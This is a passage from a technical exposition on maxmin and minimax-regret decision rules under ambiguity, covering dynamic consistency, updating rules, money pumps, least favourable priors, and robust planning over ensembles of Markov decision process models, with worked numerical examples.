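Rectangularity depends on what the agent expects to learn. The original set in the coin example is rectangular if the evidence will reveal whether $U$ happened, because heads has probability 1/2 either way, but not if the evidence will reveal only whether the events match. An agent that enlarges its set to make it rectangular for one source of evidence may still be inconsistent when different evidence arrives.

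Epstein and Schneider give an example in which enlarging the set of priors has an unattractive result. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the agent thinks that between 15 and 45 of the 90 are blue. The agent compares a bet that a ball drawn from the urn is red or green with a bet that it is blue or green, and will learn whether the ball is green before learning its exact colour.

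| Bet | Floor at the start | Floor after "not green" | Floor at the start, rectangular hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

At the start the agent prefers "blue or green", which wins with a known probability of 2/3, to "red or green". If it learns that the ball is not green, it prefers "red or green", which is now a bet on red. If the ball is green, both bets win. So the agent knows at the start that, whatever it learns, it will consider "red or green" at least as good as "blue or green". The rectangular hull removes this conflict by reversing the intuitive initial preference. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

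They think that it is natural in many others, especially where people form their beliefs one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period, and the probability of going up lies between $(1-k)/2$ and $(1+k)/2$, where $k$ measures the ambiguity. If the agent allows this whole interval at every step, whatever happened before, its set is rectangular without any enlargement. (Planning methods that let each transition probability vary separately use the same structure.)

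Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents the agent's preferences. Only the set of priors has to be rectangular, because it also reflects the agent's backward reasoning. This answers the objection that the agent has started to believe absurd things about the coin. But if the set no longer describes what the agent considers possible, its worst case may be a law that the agent has ruled out.

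### A bookie who moves early or late

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the inconsistency to a confusion between two games. In both, a bookie picks a prior from the set, the agent picks an action, and the bookie gains whatever the agent loses. The games differ in whether the bookie must pick the prior before the evidence arrives or can pick it after seeing the evidence.

If the bookie moves early, the same value of $u$ applies whether the answer is a match or a difference. A value that makes heads unlikely after a match makes it likely after a difference, so the agent can safely keep the bet. If the bookie moves late, he can pick $u = 0.3$ after a match and $u = 0.7$ after a difference, so the agent should take the 0.4. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the plan chosen in advance is an equilibrium strategy when the bookie moves early, and that updating every prior gives an equilibrium strategy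 when the bookie moves late. In either game, the agent has no reason to change strategy halfway through.

Most agents do not face a bookie, but the two games still help show which calculation suits a problem. As with the early coin toss in the 49-ball problem, guarding against the late move makes sense only if someone can alter the unknown facts in response. Otherwise, the agent that updates every prior gives up 0.1 without any benefit.

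Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition under which an agent can ignore the evidence and still follow the best plan. Suppose the agent's payoff depends on some variable, here the coin. For every distribution of that variable that the agent considers possible, the set must contain a prior that gives the variable that distribution and makes it independent of the evidence. The coin example meets this condition because a match does not change the probability of heads when $u = 0.5$. An agent betting only on the coin can therefore commit in advance to disregarding the answer.

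But ignoring the evidence isn't always right, as their version of the Monty Hall problem shows. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door for a small fee. Nobody knows how the host chooses which door to open when the car is behind door 1.

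The best plan is to always switch, which wins the car two times in three. A contestant who ignores the evidence thinks all the doors are equally good and sticks with door 1 to save the fee. A contestant who updates every prior finds that the probability that the car is behind door 1 now ranges from 0 to 1/2. The maxmin choice is then to switch with a probability of just under one half, which wins only about half the time.

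A single prior recovers the best plan. If the host is equally likely to open either of the other doors when the car is behind door 1, then door 1 keeps its probability of 1/3, and switching is best as long as the fee is small. The reduction always gives such a prior when the set of priors is convex, so, as Grünwald and Halpern note, we can view an agent that plans in advance as updating that prior alone.

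### Deciding on a treatment before or after the trial

Statisticians face the same choice when they analyse data with a set of priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for a policy maker who must decide what share of a population to treat. The policy maker minimises the highest expected regret over the priors, where regret is the gap between the welfare a choice yields and the welfare of the best choice.

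In their simplest example, a trial gives a normally distributed estimate of a treatment's average effect among the participants. The effect in the target population may differ from the effect among participants by up to a known amount $k$. Suppose $k = 1$, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the effect among participants is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. Every prior in the set assigns these probabilities, but the set places no further restriction on the effect in the target population.

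A policy maker who plans before seeing the data should treat everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative. One who waits for the data and then considers the worst case should treat 75 per cent of the population after a positive estimate and 25 per cent after a negative one. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the policy maker who plans ahead should also treat only part of the population. One optimal plan treats about 87 per cent after a positive estimate and 13 per cent after a negative one, while the policy maker who waits still treats 75 and 25 per cent.

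Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that when the policy maker can treat a fraction of the population, the approaches agree only if the sign of the effect among participants determines the sign in the target population. In this example, that would require $k$ to be at most 0.5. They explain the disagreement much as Grünwald and Halpern do, by noting that an adversarial Nature chooses the prior without seeing the data under one approach and after seeing it under the other.

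They don't recommend either approach. Waiting often makes the problem easier to solve, but they find that it can do badly by a measure that doesn't use the priors. For each possible effect among the participants, they calculate a rule's highest expected regret over all the effects that the target population could have. If $k$ is large enough and the effect that the priors allow among participants is small enough, another rule does better than the wait-and-see rule on this measure, whatever the true effect among participants.

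### Other ways to update

Some of the inconsistency might come from the updating rule. Full bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior, even those under which the evidence was very unlikely. Maximum likelihood updating applies it only to the priors that gave the evidence its highest probability. Cheng (2019) proposes a family of rules ranging from one to the other, which shrink the set part of the way towards the maximum likelihood priors before applying Bayes' rule.

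Maximum likelihood updating solves Epstein and Schneider's urn problem. News that the ball is not green is most likely if there are 45 blue balls, so the agent keeps only that prior, gives blue a probability of 3/5 and still prefers the bet on blue. But it makes no difference in the coin example, because every prior gives a match a probability of 1/2. The agent therefore keeps them all, and all of Cheng's rules lead to the same range from 0.3 to 0.7.

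These rules also work poorly when the agent starts in complete ignorance. Suppose an agent's set contains every distribution over the composition of an urn, and it draws a hundred green balls in a row, replacing each one. Under full Bayesian updating, the set still contains the prior that assigns probability 1 to the urn holding one green ball in a hundred, because the draws are unlikely but possible under that composition. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent becomes certain after a single green ball that all the balls are green. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule intended to avoid such problems, in which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in.

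Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, instead model agents who work backwards from the end and consider only outcomes that are still possible. The tradeoff is that these agents may care about when uncertainty is resolved, even if their final payoffs are the same.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different kind of rule in 1993. As Pires describes it, the agent compares options after learning $E$ by assuming that they would all have had the same result, $h$, if $E$ had not occurred. It then ranks them by its original preferences. For a maxmin agent, the value of an option $f$ after learning $E$ is

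$$\min_{p \in C}\Big(p(E)\,E_p[f \mid E] + p(E')\,E_p[h \mid E']\Big)$$

where $E'$ is the complement of $E$. As in the column calculation for the coin toss, a single prior has to serve for both branches.

The result depends on $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting $h$ to the best possible prize, which corresponds to maximum likelihood updating. Pires explains this choice as a kind of disappointment, because the agent acts as if things would have gone perfectly had $E$ not occurred. In the coin example after a match, keeping the bet is worth 0.65 under this choice and taking the sure 0.4 is worth 0.7, so the agent still takes the sure amount.

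Suppose instead that $h$ is what the agent's own plan would have given it on the other branch, which is the bet on heads. Keeping the bet after a match is then worth

$$\min_u \left(\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12(1-u)\right) = 0.5$$

and taking the sure amount is worth

$$\min_u \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 + \tfrac12(1-u)\right) = 0.35$$

The agent keeps the bet, as it planned to. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents built on sets of distributions, adopts an equivalent update to get this consistency. The agent has to remember what it would have received in circumstances it now knows did not arise. The rule also does not correct a bad plan. If the agent had planned to take the sure 0.4 after a difference, then after a match it would value keeping the bet at 0.35 and taking the sure amount at 0.4, so it would stick to that plan too.

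### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to give up something it could have kept for free. Several earlier results expose ambiguity-averse agents to losses of this kind, but they rely on stronger assumptions about the agent's preferences or foresight. Elga and Gustafsson set out to assume as little as possible. Their argument does not mention priors, so it applies to most theories of ambiguity aversion as well as to the maxmin rule. Its premises are:

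1. The agent prefers a bet on $H$ to a bet on $U$, and a bet against $H$ to a bet against $U$.
2. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so after it learns something. What it wants does not change, and it knows all this about itself.
3. After learning that a proposition is true, it compares options only by their outcomes in the states that are still possible. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.
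4. A small penalty always makes an option worse, and if the agent prefers one option to another, some penalty is small enough to leave that preference in place.
5. The agent chooses rationally at every point that it can reach without an irrational choice, and it takes its predictable later choices into account.

They first show that learning whether $H$ and $U$ match must reverse one of the agent's preferences. If the agent learns that they match, bets on $H$ and $U$ pay the same in every remaining state, so by Learning Elimination it is indifferent between them. Suppose that if it learns instead that they differ, it finds the bet on $U$ at least as good as the bet on $H$. Then it finds the bet on $U$ at least as good whatever it learns, although it started out preferring the bet on $H$.

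Suppose instead that the agent still prefers the bet on $H$ to the bet on $U$ after a difference. In the remaining states, a bet on $H$ pays the same as a bet against $U$, and a bet on $U$ pays the same as a bet against $H$, so the agent prefers betting against $U$ to betting against $H$. After a match it is indifferent between these two bets, so it finds the bet against $U$ at least as good whatever it learns. But it initially preferred the bet against $H$. Learning Elimination applies because neither answer can be negligible to an agent with the preferences in the first premise.

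We can build the pump with the numbers from the coin example. The agent starts with the bet on $H$ minus a penalty of 0.05, and this holding has a floor of 0.45. The agent can give up a further 0.05 to stop there. Otherwise it learns whether the events match and can then swap its holding for a bet on $U$.

After either answer, the penalised bet on $H$ would have a floor of 0.25 and the bet on $U$ a floor of 0.3, so the agent would make the exchange. It foresees that if it continues, it will end up with the bet on $U$, which has a floor of 0.3 today. Paying to stop leaves it with 0.4, so it pays. But it could have kept 0.45 without paying by turning down every offer.

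Ellsberg denied that ambiguity aversion amounts to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson reply that it does under very general conditions. They accept that inferring irrationality from money pumps needs further support, including an argument that agents with other preferences are safe from money pumps and answers to the many objections to money-pump arguments.

### How a maxmin agent can reply

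The fifth premise already assumes that the agent looks ahead, so foresight does not prevent a loss but only changes its kind. An agent that does not look ahead might start with a bet on $U$ plus a bonus of 0.05, which has a floor of 0.35. It swaps this for the penalised bet on $H$, which has a floor of 0.45. After learning whether the events match, it swaps again for the bet on $U$ without the bonus, which it could have kept by staying with its original bet. A defender can still say that the agent with foresight is sensible to pay to avoid evidence, because it expects to misuse the evidence by its present standards. This fairly describes an agent that cannot commit to a plan, but it concedes that the agent would be better off if it could.

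Another reply is to give up one of the premises about preferences. An agent that uses maximality has no initial preference between the bets on $H$ and $U$, since neither is better under every prior, so the argument does not apply to it. However, Gustafsson argues elsewhere that incomplete preferences lead to other money pumps. For a maxmin agent with the rectangular hull as its set of priors, both bets have a floor of 0.3, so the first premise fails. This agent avoids the pump because it is no longer averse to the ambiguity of $U$ relative to the coin.

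Learning Elimination is harder to give up. Elga and Gustafsson compare it to a lottery with 500 numbers. Once you know that the winning number is 5 or 18, you need only look at what your tickets pay on those two. But the version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule that uses the agent's own plan conflicts with it. After a difference, an agent that had planned to keep a bet on heads ranks the bet on $H$ above the bet on $U$, while an agent that had planned to keep a bet on tails has the opposite ranking. The two agents have the same priors, evidence and remaining outcomes to compare. A defender of this version has to say that the abandoned branch still matters because it was part of a hedge.

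Resolute choice reaches the same result by rejecting the fifth premise. A resolute agent chooses a plan and carries it out even if it would now prefer something else. The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have appealed to resolute choice against arguments of this type, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Gustafsson have criticised it. An obvious objection is that the agent may have no reason to follow a plan it no longer prefers. A device or a contract can remove the temptation to abandon the plan by taking the later choice away from the agent, as the experimenter's late coin toss did in the 49-ball problem.

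In the money pump, a resolute maxmin agent can do better than refusing every offer. It should plan to accept the bet on $U$ after a match, which then pays the same as the bet on $H$ but carries no penalty, and to keep the penalised bet on $H$ after a difference. This plan is worth 0.475 under every prior. It also maximises expected utility for any $u$ from 0.3 to 0.475, so the reduction holds for this agent. But in the mirror-image problem, with bets against $H$ and $U$, the corresponding plan maximises expected utility only for $u$ from 0.525 to 0.7. The resolute agent avoids both pumps, but no single prior makes both plans optimal.

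## What the guarantee loses when the rule is replaced by a prior

Even an agent that makes a single plan and keeps to it may lose the maxmin guarantee if it instead maximises expected utility under the least favourable prior. The maxmin plan is optimal under that prior, but as the bet on green showed, an option with a very low minimum expected utility across the set of priors may be optimal under it too.

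The bets on and against $E$ show how much the guarantee can fall when a prior replaces the rule. Suppose again that $P(E)$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and that the menu contains both bets and all their mixtures.

| Option | Worth if $P(E) = 0.5$ | Worth if $P(E) = 0.51$ | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bet on $E$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| bet against $E$ | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| fair coin between the bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

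Under the least favourable prior, 0.5, all three options have the same expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer the coin. The agent could break the tie by choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the set of priors, but then it would still need the set and would be using the maxmin rule.

Breaking ties also fails if the prior is slightly wrong. Suppose a computer searches for the least favourable prior and returns 0.51 instead of 0.5. The bet on $E$ is then the only best option, and its floor is 0.3, so an error of 0.01 in the prior lowers the floor by 0.2. The approximation still looks good, because the best achievable expected utility under it is 0.51, only 0.01 above the lowest possible value.

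A person who believes that $P(E)$ is 0.51 loses nothing by their own standards when they bet on $E$, but the loss matters to someone who takes the whole range seriously and uses 0.51 only because the computer produced it.

### When the prior is enough

Maximising expected utility under the least favourable prior gives the maxmin choice if only one option is best under that prior, because the maxmin choice is always among the best options under it.

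One such case is the dollar divided between green and yellow, where the equal split was the only best choice. A small error in the prior also lowers the floor only slightly here. With a prior of 0.51 for green, the chooser puts 52 cents on green, and the floor falls from 0.707 to 0.693.

Ties are unavoidable when the maxmin choice randomises over several options. Suppose it selects options $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with positive probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, and let $V$ be the best achievable expected utility under the least favourable prior $p^*$. Since the mixture is best under $p^*$,

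$$q_1 E_{p^*}[f_1] + \dots + q_n E_{p^*}[f_n] = V$$

No option is worth more than $V$ under $p^*$. If one of the $f_i$ were worth less, the average would be below $V$, so they are all worth exactly $V$. An agent that needs to randomise to protect itself is therefore indifferent, under the least favourable prior, among all the options it randomises over.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that for any fixed prior over environments, some policy that never randomises is optimal. This policy is a best response to that prior, but it need not solve the maxmin problem.

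*Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* (Chamberlain, 2000) gives an exact test for whether a best response keeps the guarantee. Suppose the set of priors is the convex hull of $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and an option $f_0$ is best under $p_0$, a weighted average of them. Then $f_0$ is a maxmin choice and $p_0$ is least favourable if and only if $f_0$ has its lowest expected utility under every $p_k$ with positive weight.

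If $f_0$ passes the test, its expected utility under $p_0$ equals its floor. So for any other option $f$,

$$\min_{p} E_p[f] \;\le\; E_{p_0}[f] \;\le\; E_{p_0}[f_0] \;=\; \min_{p} E_p[f_0]$$

and no option has a higher floor than $f_0$. In the other direction, a maxmin option's expected utility under a least favourable prior equals its floor. An average of numbers that are all at least as high as the floor can equal it only if every number with positive weight does.

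The prior of 0.5 for $E$ is the equal-weight average of priors of 0.3 and 0.7. The coin is worth 0.5 under both of those priors, so it passes, but the bet on $E$ fails because it is worth 0.3 under one and 0.7 under the other.

Chamberlain also suggests a less demanding use of the worst case. A statistician can start from a prior that seems reasonable, find the best option under it and then calculate that option's worst-case result. If this is close to the best possible guarantee, the option is attractive both under the prior and in the worst case. The 52-cent split passes this check, but the bet on $E$ does not.

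### A calculating device or a belief

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe two views of the worst-case prior. One, which they trace to the statistician I. J. Good, is that the agent should examine it as a possible opinion and judge whether it is reasonable. The other is that it is only a device for finding a robust decision. They note that the prior depends on the utility function and the constraints of the problem, whereas a belief about the world should not.

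The least favourable prior can change with the stakes even when the agent learns nothing new about $E$. If the bet against $E$ pays 2 instead of 1, the maxmin choice is to bet on $E$ with probability 2/3 and against it with probability 1/3, which has an expected payoff of 2/3 whether or not $E$ occurs. The least favourable prior moves from $P(E) = 1/2$ to $P(E) = 2/3$, where the two bets have equal expected payoffs. An agent that kept the old prior would bet against $E$, and its lowest expected payoff over the set of priors would be 0.6 instead of 2/3.

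The prior can depend on the stakes even when it has a unique best response. In an example from Hansen and Sargent, a person sees some data and must say which of two models produced them. Suppose any prior over the models is allowed, and the data are one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 under model A and 1 under model B. If a correct answer is worth 1 under either model, the maxmin rule is to name model A when the draw is below 0.5, and the least favourable prior gives each model probability 1/2.

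Halving the reward for correctly naming model B lowers the maxmin cut-off to about −0.16, and the least favourable prior gives model A a probability of only 0.21. The person's expected reward is about 0.44 under either model. Someone who kept the prior of 1/2 would raise the cut-off to 1.19, and their expected reward under model B would be only 0.21. So the person must recalculate the prior whenever the rewards change, just as a maxmin chooser needed different priors for different menus.

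If an agent treats the least favourable prior as a belief, evidence may not correct it. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, consider problems in which even unlimited data would only bound the payoffs. For example, a trial might reveal a treatment's exact effect on its participants but not how far the effect differs in another population. The data never update the agent's prior about that difference, so the decision can depend on that prior however large the trial is.

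### When the worst case is too bad

The guarantee is only useful if some options have higher floors than others. Suppose one prior in the set assigns probability 1 to a world in which every option yields 0, the lowest possible utility. Every option then has a floor of 0, so the maxmin rule ranks them all equally. This prior is least favourable, and expected utility under it also ranks them equally.

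The maxmin criterion can fail to distinguish between policies in ordinary problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if the set of priors is unrestricted, the worst-case prior can be one under which all rewards are zero. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, find the criterion often uninformative for choosing medical treatments from trial data. If all the treatments might always fail, no policy guarantees any successes, so every policy is a maxmin choice.

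When a safe option is available, the maxmin rule gives a definite choice, but that choice may ignore all the evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove this in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* for a policy maker who can keep the status quo or adopt a new policy whose effect is unknown. Keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maxmin choice under a mild condition, which holds whenever the value of the status quo is known and the new policy might do harm. They trace this objection to the rule back to Savage in 1951.

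Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and a trial gives a normally distributed estimate of a new policy's effect, with a standard deviation of 1. A policy maker is considering a plan to adopt the policy only if the estimate is at least 10. If the true effect is −1, the chance of such an estimate is about $2 \times 10^{-28}$, so the plan's expected value is about $-2 \times 10^{-28}$. Never adopting the policy guarantees 0, so the maxmin rule rejects the plan, even though it would be very valuable if the policy worked well.

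One least favourable prior in this problem puts probability 1 on an effect of −1. Never adopting the policy is the only optimal plan under this prior, so an agent who held it would make the maxmin choice. But the agent would have to be certain that the policy is harmful, and no trial result could change that belief.

One response is to restrict the set of priors. Chamberlain reports Good's argument that a minimax solution is reasonable if the agent considers only reasonable priors. Suppose the effect is either 1 or −1, and every prior in the set gives 1 a probability of at least 0.3. Under the maxmin plan, the policy maker then uses the data and adopts the policy if the estimate is above about 0.42. This helps only if the policy maker has grounds for the 0.3 bound, and someone who turned to the maxmin rule for lack of a prior may not have any.

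### Minimax regret

The usual remedy is to minimise the highest expected regret instead of maximising the lowest expected utility. A world in which no option has any benefit then doesn't affect the choice, because every option has zero regret there.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) compares the two rules for a planner who divides a population between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures between 40 and 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures between 30 and 90 per cent. The extreme cases are enough to find the planner's choice under each rule.

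| | A low, B low | A low, B high | A high, B low | A high, B high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cure rate of A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cure rate of B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Regret of giving everyone A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Regret of giving everyone B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The maxmin rule gives everyone A, because A has the higher minimum. To minimise the highest regret, the planner instead gives B to a share $x$ of the patients. The highest regret is then the larger of $0.5(1-x)$ and $0.2x$, which is lowest when $x = 5/7$. So about 71 per cent of patients receive B, and regret is at most 1/7, or about 0.14. But if both treatments are at their worst, this division cures about 33 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent if everyone receives A.

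The minimax theorem applies to regret as it does to utility. Let $b(s)$ be the highest utility that any option on the menu yields in state $s$. The expected regret of an option $f$ under a prior $p$ is $E_p[b] - E_p[f]$, which is linear in both the prior and the option. So if the menu $M$ and the set of priors $C$ are both convex and compact,

$$\min_{f \in M} \max_{p \in C} \big(E_p[b] - E_p[f]\big) = \max_{p \in C} \Big(E_p[b] - \max_{f \in M} E_p[f]\Big)$$

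Under any single prior, $E_p[b]$ does not depend on the option, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility. A minimax-regret choice from a convex menu therefore also maximises expected utility under some prior in the set.

But this prior may not be the one that supports the maxmin choice. The least favourable prior for regret maximises the gap on the right of the equation, which is the agent's expected gain from learning the state before choosing.

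In Manski's problem, a least favourable prior for the maxmin rule puts probability 1 on both cure rates being at their lowest. A planner who adopted this prior would see no value in learning the state, because they would already be certain of it. The least favourable prior for regret gives probability 2/7 to "A low, B high" and 5/7 to "A high, B low". Both treatments then have an expected cure rate of about 0.47, so a planner who adopted this prior would be indifferent between them and might give everyone A, with regret as high as 0.5 in the worst case.

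*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) notes that the two rules differ except in special cases, particularly when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. The original bets on and against $E$ are such a case. In every state, one of them pays 1, so regret is 1 minus the payoff, and both rules choose the coin.

The duality depends on the benchmark used to measure regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove it for reinforcement learning with finitely many possible environments when the benchmark is an agent that knows the true environment. They show that it can fail when the benchmark is an agent that knows only the prior. In the bets on $E$, an agent that knew $P(E)$ could match this second benchmark, so its regret would be 0 under every prior. An agent that doesn't know $P(E)$ can do no better than the coin, which falls short of the benchmark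 by 0.2 if $P(E)$ is 0.3 or 0.7.

Minimax regret also has problems. Its choice between two treatments can depend on a third that nobody will receive. Suppose the planner must give everyone the same treatment. Between A and B, the rule picks B, whose highest regret is 0.2. Now add a treatment C that cures everyone when A is high and B is low, and nobody otherwise. The highest regret is now 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C, so the planner switches from B to A.

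The rule can also give too much weight to very good outcomes. If the benefits had no upper limit, raising the best possible result for B would push the share of patients receiving it towards 100 per cent, however far-fetched that result was. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention a dispute over whether minimax regret avoids extreme pessimism in general. They think such pessimism is a more serious concern for the maxmin rule in realistic problems, and cite several in which minimax regret gives sensible advice.

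### Computing a minimax-regret rule

Ties under the least favourable prior can cause just as much trouble when the criterion is regret. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the policy maker who must apply a trial's result to a different target population. The estimate again has a standard deviation of 1, but the effects in the two populations may now differ by up to 3, and any prior consistent with that limit is allowed.

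The lowest achievable maximum expected regret is 1.5. The least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the treatment having no effect on participants, and probability 1/2 each to effects of 3 and −3 in the target population. Under this prior, the trial provides no information about the target population, so every way of using the estimate is equally good.

Many of these rules do not achieve 1.5. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many do, and that those that do can lead to different decisions. After an estimate of 3, for example, one optimal rule assigns treatment to everyone and another assigns it to about 92 per cent of the population.

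Aradillas Fernández and colleagues used an algorithm to approximate the least favourable prior. In each round, it finds the best response to the current prior and shifts probability towards the cases in which that response does badly. After 17,378 rounds, the lowest achievable expected regret under the computed prior was 1.451, within the chosen tolerance of 0.15. The best response to this prior was to treat everyone if the estimate was positive and nobody otherwise, but the expected regret of that rule can be as high as 1.744.

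Checking the best response's highest regret would have caught the problem. A best response is safe if its highest regret is no more than the expected regret under the computed prior plus the tolerance, which here is about 1.60. Another solution is to choose at random, with equal probabilities, among the best responses from all the rounds. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that this mixture is within the tolerance. In the bets on $E$, if the computed prior kept crossing 0.5, the best response would switch between the two bets, and choosing a round at random would approximate the fair coin.

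Guggenberger and Huang also average best responses, using fictitious play, in which the policy maker and an imaginary opponent take turns responding to each other's past choices. In one test, the policy maker chose between two treatments after seeing 300 patients on each. Even after they used the problem's symmetry to reduce the number, there were about $10^{13637}$ rules to mix. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes, the averaged rule's highest regret was 0.006939, compared with the known optimum of 0.006940.

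## Planning over an ensemble of models

An agent that has learned about its environment only from data can guard against errors by learning several models, called an ensemble, and choosing the plan whose lowest expected return across them is highest. This is the maxmin rule with each model as a prior. If the agent can randomise and remember what it has seen, the plan it picks also maximises expected return under some weighting of the models.

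### Policies and weights on models

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A model specifies these transition probabilities and rewards. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, either up to a fixed last step (the horizon) or discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

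A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use everything the agent has seen so far. Either kind may randomise. An agent that knows the model needs neither memory nor randomness, because some stationary deterministic policy maximises its discounted return. Memory becomes valuable when the agent doesn't know which of several models is right, because it can use its past results as evidence.

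Let $R(\pi, m_i)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $m_i$. If one model is drawn at the start with probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and then stays in force, the policy's expected return is

$$\sum_i w_i\,R(\pi, m_i)$$

which is linear in the weights. The menu of policies is convex too. An agent can toss a coin at the start and follow one policy on heads and another on tails, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that some single policy, randomising step by step, gives the same probabilities of action after every history. Stationary policies are not closed under mixing in this way. An agent that tosses a coin once between "always left" and "always right" never changes direction, and no stationary policy that sometimes goes each way can imitate it.

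With finitely many models, states and actions and a fixed horizon, the minimax theorem therefore applies:

$$\max_\pi \min_i R(\pi, m_i) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\,R(\pi, m_i)$$

The maxmin policy maximises expected return under the least favourable weights, by the same argument as for the urn. It is therefore a Bayes-adaptive policy. An agent could reach it by starting with those weights, updating them by Bayes' rule as it acts, and counting the information it expects to gain as part of each action's value.

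The result also holds for an infinite compact set of models, as long as every probability distribution over the set is allowed. The minimax theorem still applies because, as Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, discounted return varies continuously with both the policy and the transition probabilities, and the history-dependent policies form a compact set.

### A two-step example

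Suppose an agent chooses one of three arms at each of two steps. In model 1, arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0. In model 2, these rewards are swapped. A safe arm gives 0.6 in both models. The agent observes its reward, so trying A or B once reveals the model.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| safe, then A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
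| A, then whichever arm pays | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then whichever arm pays | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fair coin between the last two | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best deterministic policy is to play safe twice, which has a worst-case value of 1.2. Like the bet on white in the 49-ball problem, this policy is not optimal under any weighting of the models. If model 1 has weight $w$, trying A first is worth $1 + w$ and trying B first is worth $2 - w$, and the larger of these is always at least 1.5.

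Tossing a coin to decide which arm to try first guarantees an expected return of 1.5. No policy guarantees more, because with weights of one half on each model, no policy has an expected return above 1.5. These are the least favourable weights, and the coin toss is optimal under them. Always trying A first is also optimal under these weights, but it guarantees only 1, which is less than playing safe guarantees.

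The agent needs both the coin and the feedback. If it can learn but not randomise, the best floor is 1.2. The best floor is also 1.2 if it can randomise but never sees its payoffs, because a toss between A and B is then worth only 0.5 a step. As in the 49-ball problem, the agent must also follow the coin's result, because trying A has a lower floor than playing safe.

Learning helps more when there is more time left to use what was learned. With three steps, trying A first guarantees 2, while playing safe throughout guarantees 1.8. The best deterministic policy is now optimal under some weighting, but flipping the coin still guarantees more, 2.5.

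It also depends on whether the agent can continue after a mistake. In the two-step problem, suppose that picking an arm that pays 0 ends the episode. Trying A first now yields 2 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, so choosing between A and B by coin toss guarantees an expected total of only 1. Playing safe twice becomes the maxmin policy, and it is optimal for any weight on model 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. A Bayes-adaptive agent with such weights is just as cautious as the maxmin agent, because it can't use what it learns from a failed arm once the episode has ended.

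### Averaging models and averaging transitions

The reduction puts weights on whole models. Averaging the models' transition probabilities is a different operation, and it can reverse the choice of policy.

Suppose a job has two steps and succeeds only if a machine works at both. In one model the machine always works, and in the other it never does. With equal weights on the two models, the job succeeds with probability 1/2. If we average the transition probabilities instead, the machine works half the time at each step, independently, and the job succeeds with probability 1/4. Return is linear in the weights on models, but not, in general, in the transition probabilities.

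In the two-step example, averaging the models step by step treats the model as redrawn at every step. A and B then each give a reward of 1 half the time, regardless of earlier rewards, so there is nothing to learn and the optimal policy is to play safe for a return of 1.2. Putting equal weights on whole models treats the model as drawn once, which makes trying A or B optimal, for a return of 1.5.

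Grand-Clément proves that if the transition probabilities are redrawn independently at every step, and the agent doesn't see the draws, the return depends only on their mean at each step. Because the draws are independent, the agent can't learn anything about later draws from earlier steps.

So taking the convex hull of a set of transition probabilities can lower an option's floor, although taking the convex hull of a set of priors never changes it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent has two actions in a start state. In one model, the first action leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0; the other model swaps these outcomes. The agent then returns to the start, and the cycle repeats forever.

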